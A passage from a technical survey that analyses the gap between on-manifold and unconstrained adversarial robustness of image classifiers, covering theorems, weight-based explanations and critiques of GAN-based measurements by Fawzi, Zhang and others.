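The point p is a generated image, and f(p) = f̃(x′) ≠ f̃(x) = f(x). Since r_in(x) is the smallest distance from x to a generated image with a different label, r_in(x) ≤ ‖x − p‖. Together with the previous line, this gives ‖x − x′‖ ≥ ½ · r_in(x). This bound holds for every x′ that changes the label, including the nearest one, which proves the theorem.

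The proof works for any norm and any generator, and it doesn't use the Gaussian distribution of the latent vectors or the smoothness of g. It also explains the factor of two in the limits. If every classifier has r_unc of at most B on some share of the generated images, then so does f̃, and r_in is therefore at most 2B on the same share for both f̃ and the original f.

### When the modified classifier loses robustness

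If the range is convex, such as a line or a plane, and we measure Euclidean distance, the unconstrained robustness of f̃ equals its in-distribution robustness (r_unc = r_in), because moving an input by some distance moves its closest point in the range by at most that distance. For instance, the modification turns the tilted two-pixel classifier into sign(x₁), which raises its unconstrained robustness at (2, 0) from 0.20 to 2.

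When the range is curved, r_unc can be as small as r_in/2. Let the range be a U-shaped curve in the plane, with vertical arms at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1 and a semicircle of radius 1 joining them at the bottom. Suppose f labels the left half "A" and the right half "B", and the arms are at least 1 long. From the tip of the left arm, the nearest image labelled "B" is the tip of the right arm, so r_in = 2. But an unconstrained perturbation can move straight across the gap, and just past the halfway point the right arm becomes the closest part of the curve and f̃ outputs "B", so r_unc = 1.

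The loss varies along the same curve. Near the bottom, where the two labels meet, the curve is almost straight and the two distances are almost equal. Where the semicircle joins the left arm, r_in is √2 and r_unc is 1. From about 0.73 above that point upward, r_in is 2 and r_unc is still 1.

This part of the gap comes from the shape of the data, because no other classifier with the same labels on the curve could do better at both tips. The tips are a distance of 2 apart. If the left tip had an unconstrained robustness above 1, its label would extend past the middle of the straight segment between them, leaving less than 1 for the right tip. In general, the values of r_unc for two images with different labels add up to at most the distance between the images.

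With other norms, r_unc can be smaller than r_in even when the data lie on a straight line. An example is the line of points (t, t/2), with distance measured in the maximum norm and a label that changes at t = 4/3. At the origin, r_in is 4/3. The perturbation (1, 1) has size 1 in this norm, and the closest point on the line to (1, 1) is (4/3, 2/3), where the label changes. So r_unc is 1, three quarters of r_in.

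### Conditions on the guarantee

Theorem 2 limits the gap only for the modified classifier f̃. The ratio r_in/r_unc is between 1 and 2 for f̃ but can be arbitrarily large for the original network f. Fawzi and colleagues measured a ratio close to 2 for their most complex network on house numbers, and they consider this consistent with the theorem because the modification tends to make a classifier more complicated. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a ratio of 2 in an unmodified network, however complex.

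The guarantee also depends on finding the closest image exactly. If the search returns an image up to c times as far from the input as the closest one, the proof still works with 1 + c in place of 2, so r_unc is at least r_in/(1 + c), or a quarter of r_in when c = 3. In practice, the search uses gradient descent over latent vectors, which can stop at a local minimum and doesn't guarantee any value of c.

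For a real photograph at distance e from its closest generated image p, the same steps give r_unc ≥ ½ · r_in(p) − e. If the generator reproduces the photograph so poorly that e exceeds half of r_in(p), the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

Finally, the search must use the norm in which we measure robustness. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies two classes on concentric spheres. The best boundary for Euclidean perturbations is a third sphere halfway between them. The best boundary for maximum-norm perturbations comes much closer to the inner sphere in places, and its Euclidean distance from that sphere shrinks like 1/√d in d dimensions. With radii 1 and 2 and d = 3,072, the paper's formula gives a distance of about 0.03, compared with 0.5 for the halfway sphere. So if f̃ chose the closest image by the maximum norm, a Euclidean perturbation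 of about 0.03 could change its label at some points of the inner sphere, even though r_in there is 1, more than 30 times larger.

### The best achievable robustness

Zhang and colleagues make a related argument without losing a factor of two. They count errors instead of changed predictions and consider all classifiers with an error rate of at least α. In Remark 4.6, they state that the best robust accuracy among these classifiers is the same whether the attacker must stay on the image manifold or may use any perturbation within the budget ε.

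One direction is immediate, because restricting the attacker can only help the classifier. For the other direction, let f be any classifier with an error rate of at least α. Define a new classifier h_f that makes the same mistakes as f on the manifold and returns the true label on every other input, on or off the manifold. h_f has the same error rate as f, so its error rate is also at least α. All of its errors are on the manifold, so an attacker gains nothing by leaving it. The unconstrained robust accuracy of h_f therefore equals the in-distribution robust accuracy of f, and the best values over all such classifiers are equal.

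This requires every input to have a true label, including inputs that look like noise. Given such labels, the equality holds if the classes are more than ε apart or if the attacker may move to images of any class, a condition that Zhang and colleagues don't state. Their definition of in-distribution risk only lets the attacker move to images of the same class as the starting image. If another class lies within ε, an error there counts against h_f but not against f, and the equality can fail.

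Under this convention, if f is right everywhere on the U-shaped curve, then h_f is right everywhere in the plane, and its changes of label between the arms are correct by definition. A gap in errors therefore depends on the particular classifier, because another classifier that agrees with it on the data has no gap. When we count changed predictions instead of errors, any gap larger than a factor of two also depends on the classifier.

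The remark doesn't provide a way to train such a classifier. Building h_f requires knowing the true label of every input, and if f makes any errors on the manifold, h_f is wrong at those points and right at points arbitrarily close by. Zhang and colleagues instead use the remark to treat the in-distribution robustness of a trained network as a lower bound on what some classifier could achieve against unconstrained attacks. This is valid for the true in-distribution robustness, but not for a measured value, which may be too high.

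### Weights that training never changes

If better classifiers exist, why does ordinary training not find them? The simplest case is a linear classifier, sign(θ · x), on data that lie in a flat subspace. Split the weights θ into a part θ_on within the subspace and a part θ_off perpendicular to it. The score of every data point depends only on θ_on. The label changes at distance |θ · x|/‖θ_on‖ within the subspace and at distance |θ · x|/‖θ‖ without restriction, so

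r_in / r_unc = ‖θ‖/‖θ_on‖ = √(1 + ‖θ_off‖²/‖θ_on‖²)

The data don't constrain θ_off. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of training images to the weights, and those images have no component outside the subspace, so θ_off keeps its random initial value throughout training.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this to a simple neural network with m inputs and H hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive. The network adds up the hidden values with fixed weights of ±1/√H, and the sign of the result is the label. They assume that the data lie exactly in a linear subspace, that the first-layer weights are initialized as independent Gaussians with variance 1/m, and that (stochastic) gradient descent trains only this layer.

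The parts of the weights that are perpendicular to the data stay at their random starting values, as in the linear case. They also have no influence on training, so they are independent of everything the network learns. This makes it easy to estimate how strongly the output reacts to changes that leave the subspace. If ρ is the share of hidden neurons that are active at a given data point, and γ is the share of the m dimensions that are perpendicular to the data, then the random contributions of the active neurons add up to an off-subspace gradient with an average squared length of ργ. Melamed and colleagues prove that its length is at least √(ργ/2) and at most √(2ργ), where each bound holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−γm/16).

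For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with 20-dimensional data and half of the neurons active, the gradient is between 0.5 and 1. If the gradient stayed constant, a network output of 1 would fall to zero within a distance of about 2, compared with an image length of about 55 when every pixel value is around 1. The gradient may change, however, because neurons switch on and off as the input changes.

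Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that a perturbation outside the subspace can change the label. To construct it, they add the off-subspace weights of all neurons that count against the current label and subtract those of all neurons that count for it. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each neuron's input changes mainly because of its own term in the sum. The perturbation thus raises the input to neurons that count against the label and lowers the input to those that count for it. Its direction is the same for every data point, apart from a sign that depends on the current label.

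This second theorem requires far more dimensions perpendicular to the subspace, at least 32 · (H − 1) · log(H²m). For inputs with 3,072 coordinates, a network can meet this condition only if it has at most eight hidden neurons, however few dimensions the data have. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a limitation of their proof technique. The bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. If a quarter of all neurons are active and count against the label, the bound is more than 45 times the network's output, which for an output of 1 or more is close to or above the length of the image itself. The theorem shows how the required perturbation scales as networks and inputs grow, but it doesn't establish that small perturbations exist for networks of ordinary size.

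Their explanation also predicts how to reduce the gap. Smaller starting weights reduce the off-subspace gradient in proportion. A penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights multiplies the untrained parts of the weights by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the step size. Shrinking these parts by a factor of √(2m), about 78 for CIFAR-10, reduces the gradient to at most 1/√m, which corresponds to perturbations about as long as the image. This takes about 44,000 steps with ηλ = 0.0001. Tanay and Griffin had already found the same effect of regularisation in linear support vector machines.

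Melamed and colleagues tested the prediction on a three-layer network, which their theorems don't cover. They used two datasets: points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They divided the starting weights of the first layer by various factors and attacked 200 points with PGD. Smaller starting weights made the network more robust to perturbations outside the data subspace and to unrestricted ones, but had almost no effect on robustness to perturbations within the subspace. One would expect this if the gap between unrestricted robustness and robustness within the subspace comes from weights that the data don't determine.

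Real images satisfy the assumption only approximately. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 directions for 95%. The remaining directions contain a little variance, so training changes the weights there, but only weakly. Curvature is a more serious problem for the theory. The directions perpendicular to a curved manifold differ from point to point, and the data as a whole may span the entire space, in which case training leaves no part of the weights completely unchanged. Melamed and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

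### The volume around a low-dimensional manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell do allow curved manifolds. They assume that each class has its own manifold and call a classifier robust at budget ε if it correctly classifies every input in the ε-tube, the set of all inputs within ε of the data. The tube has the full dimension m of the input space, even though the data have only d dimensions. The difference m − d is the codimension, the number of independent directions that lead away from the manifold at each point.

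They ask how much of this tube a training set can cover. Adversarial training at best makes the classifier right within a ball of radius ε around each training image. For a fixed number n of training images, they prove that these balls cover a share of the tube of order

(2π/(m − d))^(d/2) · n · εᵈ / V

where V is the d-dimensional volume of the manifold. The theorem uses Euclidean distance and requires ε to be small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself where the manifold curves.

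The share of the tube that the balls cover goes to zero as the codimension grows. At a distance s along the manifold from its training image, a ball of radius ε reaches only √(ε² − s²) away from the manifold. In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume is at a distance close to ε from the manifold, and the balls reach that far only directly above the training images. If the manifold is a flat 20-dimensional cube in 3,072 dimensions, and the training images form a regular grid dense enough that every point of the cube is within ε of one, the balls cover all of the data. But by the paper's formula, they cover at most about 10⁻²⁰ of the tube.

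This number describes what training guarantees, and a classifier can still be right outside the balls. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. Suppose the classes are at least D apart and every data point is within distance s of a training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the nearest-neighbour classifier is right in the whole ε-tube if s ≤ D − 2ε. A classifier guaranteed to be right only within balls of radius D/2 around the training images needs s ≤ D/2 − ε, which is half the distance. For two parallel flat patches, they show that the second classifier needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many training images, or about a thousand times when d = 20.

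The nearest-neighbour classifier is a version of f̃ that searches a finite sample instead of the whole range. As the sample becomes denser, s goes to zero and the condition becomes ε ≤ D/2. This agrees with Theorem 2, since r_in is at least D for a classifier that is right on all the data.

### Why high codimension need not cause fragility

More unused directions can even make the best classifier more robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, studied two classes whose latent vectors follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and identity covariance. The generator multiplies the latent vector by a matrix M, then transforms each pixel with an increasing function φ whose slope is at least some positive constant. They measured the boundary risk, the probability that a classifier labels an image correctly but changes its answer under some perturbation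 within the budget.

For the classifier with the lowest possible error rate, they prove that the boundary risk goes to zero as the number of pixels m grows, provided that

ε · m^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ → 0

Here p ≥ 2 specifies the norm of the perturbation (p = 2 for Euclidean, p = ∞ for the maximum norm), and σ is the smallest factor by which M stretches any latent direction. The same result holds when the label is random with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the latent coordinates. The optimal classifier recovers the latent vector from the image and discards the component perpendicular to the range of M. If σ is large, a pixel perturbation of fixed length moves the recovered latent vector very little.

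Suppose φ leaves its input unchanged, the two classes are equally common with means of length 1, and M stretches every latent direction by √(m/d), so that each pixel has a variance of about 1. A Euclidean budget of 1 then gives a boundary risk of 34% when there are as many latent coordinates as pixels. The risk is under 3% with 3,072 pixels and 35 latent coordinates, the intrinsic dimension that Javanmard and Mehrabi cite for CIFAR-10. Part of this improvement comes from keeping the budget at 1 while the image vectors get longer. In the maximum norm, the condition for the same M is that ε · √d goes to zero, which does not depend on the number of pixels.

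Javanmard and Mehrabi also show that other classifiers don't share this robustness. A classifier that looks only at the sign of the first pixel has a boundary risk above a positive constant, whatever the two dimensions are. For linear classifiers and a φ that leaves its input unchanged, their condition contains an additional factor, ‖θ‖/‖θ_on‖ in the notation above, which equals r_in/r_unc.

They also prove that adversarial training removes the problem in this linear setting. The worst perturbation of Euclidean norm ε lowers the score in favour of the correct label by ε‖θ‖. Off-subspace weights increase this reduction without affecting the score on clean data, so the optimal solution sets them to zero. For nonlinear φ, they support the claim only with simulations.

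### Sensitivity without a low-dimensional manifold

Unused directions are not the only source of errors under small perturbations. Vilucchio and colleagues analysed linear classifiers on Gaussian data that can fill the whole space. In that case every perturbed input is a possible data point, so r_in and r_unc are the same. There can still be consistent attacks, which flip the prediction without changing the score behind the true label. With Euclidean perturbations, such an attack exists at x exactly when

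ε · ‖θ_⊥‖ ≥ |θ · x|

where θ_⊥ is the part of the learned weights perpendicular to the true weights.

Suppose the data vary equally in all directions and have a typical length of 1, and the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights is 0.99. By their formula, a budget of 0.1 allows a consistent attack on 11% of inputs in 100 dimensions and 84% in 10,000 dimensions. More training data brings the learned weights closer to the true ones. But with a fixed number of examples per dimension and the continuous priors they consider for the true weights, even the best possible estimator leaves some misalignment, because the data carry some information about every direction but not enough to determine the weights exactly.

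The formula also covers data with different variances in different directions. Variance along the learned weights makes the typical score larger, which protects the classifier. Any weight on a direction in which the data don't vary adds to ‖θ_⊥‖ without providing this protection. In the two-pixel example, the weight of 10 on the unused pixel allows a consistent attack of size 0.2 on 68% of images.

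In a second model, Vilucchio and colleagues let the attacker change the latent vector instead of the pixels. The image is a linear function of the latent vector plus independent noise in every pixel. Weights perpendicular to the range of this function respond only to the noise. They make the typical score larger without giving the latent attacker more influence, so they make a consistent latent attack less likely to exist. But an attacker who can change pixels directly can exploit them. Training that puts more weight on these directions can therefore make a classifier look more robust in latent space while making it more fragile in image space.

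## Measurements on images generated by GANs

The theorems allow the gap between r_in and r_unc to be anything from zero to infinity, so its size for trained networks has to be measured. Fawzi and colleagues measured all three distances in 2018 on images from a small GAN. Zhang and colleagues used conditional GANs in 2020 and counted errors instead of changed predictions. In both experiments, classifiers looked much more robust when the perturbed image had to stay in the generator's range. The size of the measured difference depends on how well the searches through the generator worked.

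### Three distances for six classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues used DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, with 100 latent coordinates. They trained one generator on SVHN images resized to 64 by 64 pixels and a similar one on CIFAR-10. For the SVHN classifiers, they trained a LeNet with two convolutional layers and ResNets with 18 and 101 layers. For CIFAR-10, they used a VGG-type network with 11 convolutional layers, a 28-layer Wide ResNet, and the adversarially trained Wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues.

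They used DeepFool to find short perturbations. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current point, steps to the closest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. They divided r_Z by the average length of a latent vector, and r_in and r_unc by the average length of an image. They reported the 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the images do not exceed. The table gives these values in thousandths, and the last column is the ratio of the two columns before it.

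| Images | Classifier | Error rate | r_Z | r_in | r_unc | r_in / r_unc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | LeNet | 11% | 6.1 | 33 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 6.1 | 31 | 11 | 2.8 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 6.6 | 31 | 14 | 2.2 |
| SVHN | Theoretical limit | – | 16 | 360 | 360 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 5.5% | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.23 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 3.0 | 5.9 | 0.20 | 30 |
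| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 3.6 | 8.3 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Theoretical limit | – | 16 | 100 | 100 | – |

The DCGAN images have no true labels, so the error rates must refer to real images, while the distances refer to generated ones.

Some of the unconstrained distances are extremely small. If a typical pixel value is about half of the maximum, a relative distance of 0.20 thousandths means the average pixel changes by about 0.03 of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so it couldn't record such a change.

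All six classifiers are well below the theoretical limits on robustness. Their latent robustness is about 2.5 times lower than the limit on SVHN and 4 to 6 times lower on CIFAR-10. In image space, r_in is 11 to 12 times lower than the limit on SVHN and 12 to 21 times lower on CIFAR-10. The gap is thus 3 to 5 times larger in image space than in latent space, as one would expect if the image-space limit overestimates how far the generator stretches a typical step, which Fawzi and colleagues suspect.

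The shortfall in latent robustness comes from the classifiers themselves. For the VGG network, a quarter of the latent vectors are within 0.025 of a different label, whereas the theorem guarantees this for only about 4%. The network's decision boundary in latent space must therefore be larger, or pass through denser regions, than ten equally common labels require.

### Complexity, accuracy and adversarial training

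Fawzi and colleagues observe that the gap between r_in and r_unc shrinks as the classifier becomes more complex. On SVHN, the ratio r_in/r_unc falls from 8.5 for LeNet to 2.2 for ResNet-101. Nearly all of this change comes from r_unc, which is 3.6 times as large for ResNet-101, while r_in falls slightly. The error rate drops from 11% to 4.2%, but latent robustness, r_Z, rises by only 8%, so measuring it alone would show almost no difference between the three networks.

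The CIFAR-10 results don't fit the pattern of complexity narrowing the gap between r_in and r_unc. The standard Wide ResNet is deeper and more accurate than the VGG network, but it has a larger r_in and a smaller r_unc, so its ratio of r_in to r_unc is 30, compared with 21 for the VGG. Rounding in the published figures can't explain the difference, since the first ratio would still be above 28 and the second below 22. Complexity therefore doesn't always narrow the gap, though two networks with one reported result each are too few to establish that it widens the gap on CIFAR-10.

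Adversarial training had a much larger effect. Compared with the standard Wide ResNet, the adversarially trained one has ten times the r_unc, 1.4 times the r_in and 1.2 times the r_Z. This is roughly what one would expect from training on pixel perturbations, most of which lead out of the generator's range. The adversarially trained network is the least accurate of the three CIFAR-10 networks and has the smallest gap. It may also differ from the standard network in other ways, because Fawzi and colleagues took it from Mądry and colleagues instead of training the two together.

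None of these ratios describes a typical image, because each divides one percentile by another instead of taking a percentile of the per-image ratios. Suppose that half of the images have r_in = 10 and r_unc = 1, and the other half have r_in = r_unc = 2. The 25th percentile is 2 for r_in and 1 for r_unc, so the ratio of percentiles is 2, although the ratio for every image is either 10 or 1. A published ratio of 30 could therefore come from a gap that is far larger for some images and absent for others. Checking this would require computing the ratio for each image and reporting the distribution.

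### The gap that dimensions alone would produce

An attacker restricted to a few directions needs a longer perturbation, even if those directions are unrelated to images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) calculates that a random vector in m dimensions is about √(m/d) times as long as its projection onto a d-dimensional plane. For a linear classifier whose weights point in a random direction, r_in/r_unc is also about √(m/d), which gives a rough baseline for the measured ratios.

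The SVHN images have 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 coordinates and the generator has 100 latent coordinates, so the yardstick is √(12,288/100), or about 11. All three SVHN ratios are smaller, so these classifiers are relatively more sensitive to changes within the generator's range than a randomly oriented linear classifier would be, as one would hope if they had learned something about digits. For CIFAR-10 the yardstick is √(3,072/100), or about 5.5. The adversarially trained network is below this, at 4.2, and the two standard networks are far above it, at 21 and 30.

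The CIFAR-10 generator may effectively use fewer than 100 directions, which would raise the yardstick, but even with 20, the number of degrees of freedom that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for one CIFAR-10 class, the yardstick would be only about 12. It would reach 21 or 30 only if the generator varied its images in about seven or four directions, respectively. It seems more likely that the standard networks respond strongly to patterns that DCGAN hardly varies, or that the search for r_in missed closer images. The yardstick also assumes a linear classifier and a flat range, so this comparison is not conclusive.

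### Robust accuracy on digits and photographs

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on generated images. The generators were conditional, so every image came with a class label. They used ACGAN to produce 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in the style of MNIST. For photographs they used BigGAN and chose ten ImageNet classes to match those of CIFAR-10, such as airliners for aeroplanes and bullfrogs for frogs. They reduced these images from 128 by 128 to 32 by 32 pixels and called the set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images ImageNet10.

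They compared three training methods. Adv-Train is adversarial training with PGD, and TRADES is a variant that balances accuracy against robustness. LP-Certify trains on a loss derived from a mathematical guarantee of robustness, and they used it only on the digits because it didn't scale well to the photographs. Training allowed perturbations of up to 3 in Euclidean distance, or 2 for LP-Certify. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images and under PGD attacks, along with the upper bound from their Theorem 4.4.

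| Images | Training method | No attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | LP-Certify | 88.3% | 74.0% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| Digits | Adv-Train | 97.2% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| Digits | TRADES | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| Digits | Ceiling | – | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet10 | Adv-Train | 82.1% | 67.8% | 47.1% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet10 | TRADES | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |
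| ImageNet10 | Ceiling | – | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |

On ImageNet10, the better method reaches 49.1% at ε = 2, against a ceiling of 81.8%. The gap grows from 33 percentage points at ε = 2 to 52 at ε = 3. The networks' results are averages over ten trials with standard deviations of at most 0.6 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that either better training methods exist or something other than this geometric limit constrains classifiers.

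However, the ceiling for photographs is weaker than it looks, because it assumes an error rate of 15% and both networks make more errors than that even without an attack. At ε = 1, the ceiling of 83.5% is above the clean accuracy of either network, so it doesn't constrain them.

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) identified one reason classifiers fall short of this kind of upper bound on robustness. The bound must hold even for a classifier whose mistakes are where they do the least harm. For two Gaussian classes, they proved that this region is a half-space at the outer edge of one class, far from the boundary between the classes. Real classifiers make most of their mistakes near that boundary, where more images are close by.

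For an error rate of 5% and a latent step of length 1, the earlier ceiling of 74% is reached when the mistakes fill a half-space at the edge, which leaves 26% of the latent vectors vulnerable. If the mistakes instead fill a narrow strip through the middle, 71% are vulnerable.

Zhang and Evans therefore considered only classifiers whose mistakes fall on images that people also find ambiguous. Their measure of ambiguity for an image is

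1 − (share of annotators who chose the assigned label) + (largest share who chose any other label)

The measure is 0 when all annotators agree with the assigned label, 1 when another label is equally popular, and 2 when all agree on a different label. The study computed it from CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, and found that state-of-the-art networks make their errors on images with high values. Requiring every classifier's errors to have high values gave much lower ceilings on CIFAR-10 than the same kind of estimate without labels. The study used real photographs and no generator, so its results don't correct the numbers for ImageNet10. But they suggest that ordinary training can't close all of the gap between the trained networks and the ceiling in the table.

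Zhang and colleagues also estimated robust accuracy against attackers who must stay in the generator's range. They tested each network every five training epochs and published the results as curves. In every setting, the in-distribution accuracy was much higher than the unconstrained accuracy and closer to the ceiling, especially on ImageNet10. They took this as evidence that current networks are far from the best achievable robustness, but it is good evidence only if their search rarely missed an adversarial image.

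### Searching the range of a generator

An in-distribution attacker can't use standard PGD, because the attack changes the latent vector z while the budget limits the distance between images. To bring an image back within the budget, the attacker would have to find a latent vector whose image is close enough to the original, which is itself a difficult optimisation problem.

Zhang and colleagues instead put the distance into the objective. For an image x of class y, they minimise over z

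‖G(z, y) − x‖₂ + λ · ℓ(f(G(z, y)), y)

Here G is the conditional generator, and ℓ is an adversarial loss that decreases as f gets closer to mislabelling the generated image. The class y stays fixed, so the search covers only images that the generator produces for that class. The objective doesn't limit the distance from x, so after the search they count only the mislabelled images within ε of x.

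If the weight λ is too small, the distance term dominates and the search stays near x without finding an error, while with too large a λ the search finds an error but may go far beyond the budget. The right value differs from image to image, so Zhang and colleagues start with λ = 1 and adjust it over five rounds, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. Each round takes up to 10,000 gradient steps.

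The starting point matters too. For the digits, they started from random noise and first minimised the distance ‖G(z, y) − x‖₂ alone, to get a latent vector whose image was close to x. This didn't work for the photographs, because even the optimised image was too far from x for small budgets, so they started from z*, the latent vector that had generated x.

The image x was in the range of the generator, so a solution with distance zero existed, yet gradient descent didn't come within a small ε of it. A search that can't find an image known to be there may also miss adversarial images. Starting from z* guarantees one point within the budget, but it favours images whose latent vectors are near z*. As in the horseshoe example, other images may look almost the same as x but have distant latent vectors. For the digits, Zhang and colleagues report that the optimised start worked better than z*,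 even though z* reproduces x exactly. The result of the search therefore depends on where it starts, which wouldn't happen if it reliably found the closest adversarial image.

An image counts as robust whenever the search fails. If the search failed on every correctly labelled image, the measured in-distribution accuracy would equal the clean accuracy, which is 82% to 83% for the ImageNet10 networks. The ceilings there are 80.0% to 83.5%, so a useless search would also produce results close to the ceiling. The measured results were closest to the ceiling on ImageNet10, where the first way of starting the search had failed. This closeness is no evidence that the search worked, though it doesn't show that the search was useless either. The pixel attack can fail too, but probably less often, because it starts at x itself and doesn't have to work through a generator.

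The r_in values of Fawzi and colleagues may also be too high because DeepFool minimises the change to its own input, which for f(g(z)) is the latent vector z. This is right for r_Z but not for r_in. They name DeepFool as the algorithm for all perturbations but don't explain how they adapted it to minimise the distance between images. If the r_in values are just the image distances reached by short latent steps, they could be considerable overestimates.

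For example, let g(z₁, z₂) = (10z₁, z₂), and suppose the label changes when z₁ + z₂ reaches 1. From z = (0, 0), the shortest latent step that changes the label leads to (0.5, 0.5), whose image (5, 0.5) is about 5 away from the original image. The nearest image with a different label is only about 1 away, and the attacker reaches it by changing almost nothing but z₂. The latent search therefore overestimates the image distance by a factor of about 5. Correcting an error of this size would bring the ratio of 30 for the standard Wide ResNet down to about 6, close to the yardstick of 5.5.

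### Later measurements on real images

Replacing a generator's curved range with a flat approximation avoids searching through the generator. Projection onto a plane is exact and fast, so an attack within the plane is almost as easy as an attack on pixels. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* did this for real images. It trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and found the directions in which the rebuilt image changes as the compressed code changes. It treated the plane spanned by these directions as the set of plausible changes, and its attack projected every gradient step onto this plane.

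The average distance to a changed label within the plane was 3.6 times the unconstrained distance for MNIST, 6.2 times for CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times for ImageNet. Attacks restricted to directions perpendicular to the plane needed distances only 1% to 3% larger than unconstrained attacks. The planes had 16, 128 and 3,584 dimensions, and random planes of the same sizes would have given factors of about 7, 4.9 and 6.5. The measured factors for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are close to these, so most of the gap between in-plane and unconstrained distances on those two datasets could come from the number of directions available, even if the classifiers have no special weakness in directions away from the data.

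These measurements have their own problems. The average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its rebuilt version was 7.9, while the average perturbation within the plane was 1.9 long, so the plane belongs to a point much further from the original image than the perturbation reaches. The attack within the plane took steps of 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and stopped at the first changed label, so it could overshoot the decision boundary by up to 1.2. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet autoencoders covered only two classes each.

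The unconstrained CIFAR-10 distance in this experiment averaged about 0.30, or roughly 1% of the length of a photograph whose typical pixel value is half the maximum. On DCGAN images, the 25th percentile for the standard networks was about 0.02%. These are different statistics from different networks, but a factor of fifty is large. One possible reason is that many DCGAN images don't clearly show any of the ten classes and therefore lie close to a boundary. In that case, we can learn little about photographs from distances measured on DCGAN images, even if the ratio between r_in and r_unc were similar.

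*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares attacks limited to the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images of a class vary most with attacks limited to the 500 in which they vary least. Using equal numbers removes the advantage of having more directions. Attacks in the top 500 directions reduced the accuracy of a standard Wide ResNet to 12%, compared with 22% for the bottom 500 and about 5% for unrestricted attacks. For this network, attacks in high-variance directions were therefore at least as effective as attacks in low-variance ones. A step along a high-variance direction can still leave a curved manifold, so the result doesn't show that the perturbed images are natural. The figures for an adversarially trained network are harder to use because the order in which the text gives them contradicts the paper's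 conclusion.

The same work also attacked latent vectors of conditional generators. On CIFAR-10, a standard network kept 3.4% accuracy under the latent attack and 5.4% under the pixel attack, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger. This doesn't contradict the finding that r_in is larger than r_unc. The latent budget (0.1) and the pixel budget (8/255) are in different units, and they acknowledge that the latent attack produces images far from the original. The latent attack measured latent robustness, and it can fool a network at image distances much greater than r_unc.

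More recent attacks use the VAE of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. *Latent Magic* (2023) found that changes to the VAE's latent vectors fooled classifiers about as often as changes to pixels. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) changes the latent vector to raise a classifier's loss, with a penalty when the decoded image exceeds a pixel budget. This objective is close to that of Zhang and colleagues, but the aim is to fool other classifiers, not to find the closest adversarial image. Both papers report attack success rates and don't compare r_in with r_unc. They also use only the VAE, which compresses and rebuilds images but doesn't by itself turn Gaussian noise into natural photographs. They therefore don't repeat the 2018 and 2020 measurements with a better generator.

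Classifiers have improved as well. The robust network in the 2018 experiment was 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that network first in the CIFAR-10 ranking of RobustBench, a public comparison of defences. For Euclidean perturbations of length 0.5, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 87.28% accuracy for a recent network. If further adversarial training again raises r_unc much more than r_in, the gap between them should be smaller for these networks than the factor of 4 in 2018. These rankings cover only unconstrained attacks, so they cannot confirm this.

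At this level of robustness, the true class of a perturbed image can be uncertain in the pixel measurements too. In the 2024 study, people also failed to classify many of the attacked images that the best network had misclassified. Some of the perturbations that determine r_unc for such a network therefore make the image ambiguous or change its class, even though they are within the usual budget.

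## Latent distance used as a robustness score

Fawzi and colleagues measured latent robustness alongside the two image-space distances. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2021), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, proposed using latent distance as a score for comparing classifiers. They wanted to test classifiers against changes that could occur naturally, such as a different pose or facial feature, which pixel perturbations almost never resemble. In their experiments, the score rose with accuracy on ordinary images but changed little with training that made classifiers much more robust to pixel changes. The interpretation of this result depends partly on how the generator arranges its latent space, which can change while the images stay the same.

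### Accuracy on generated, rebuilt and noisy images

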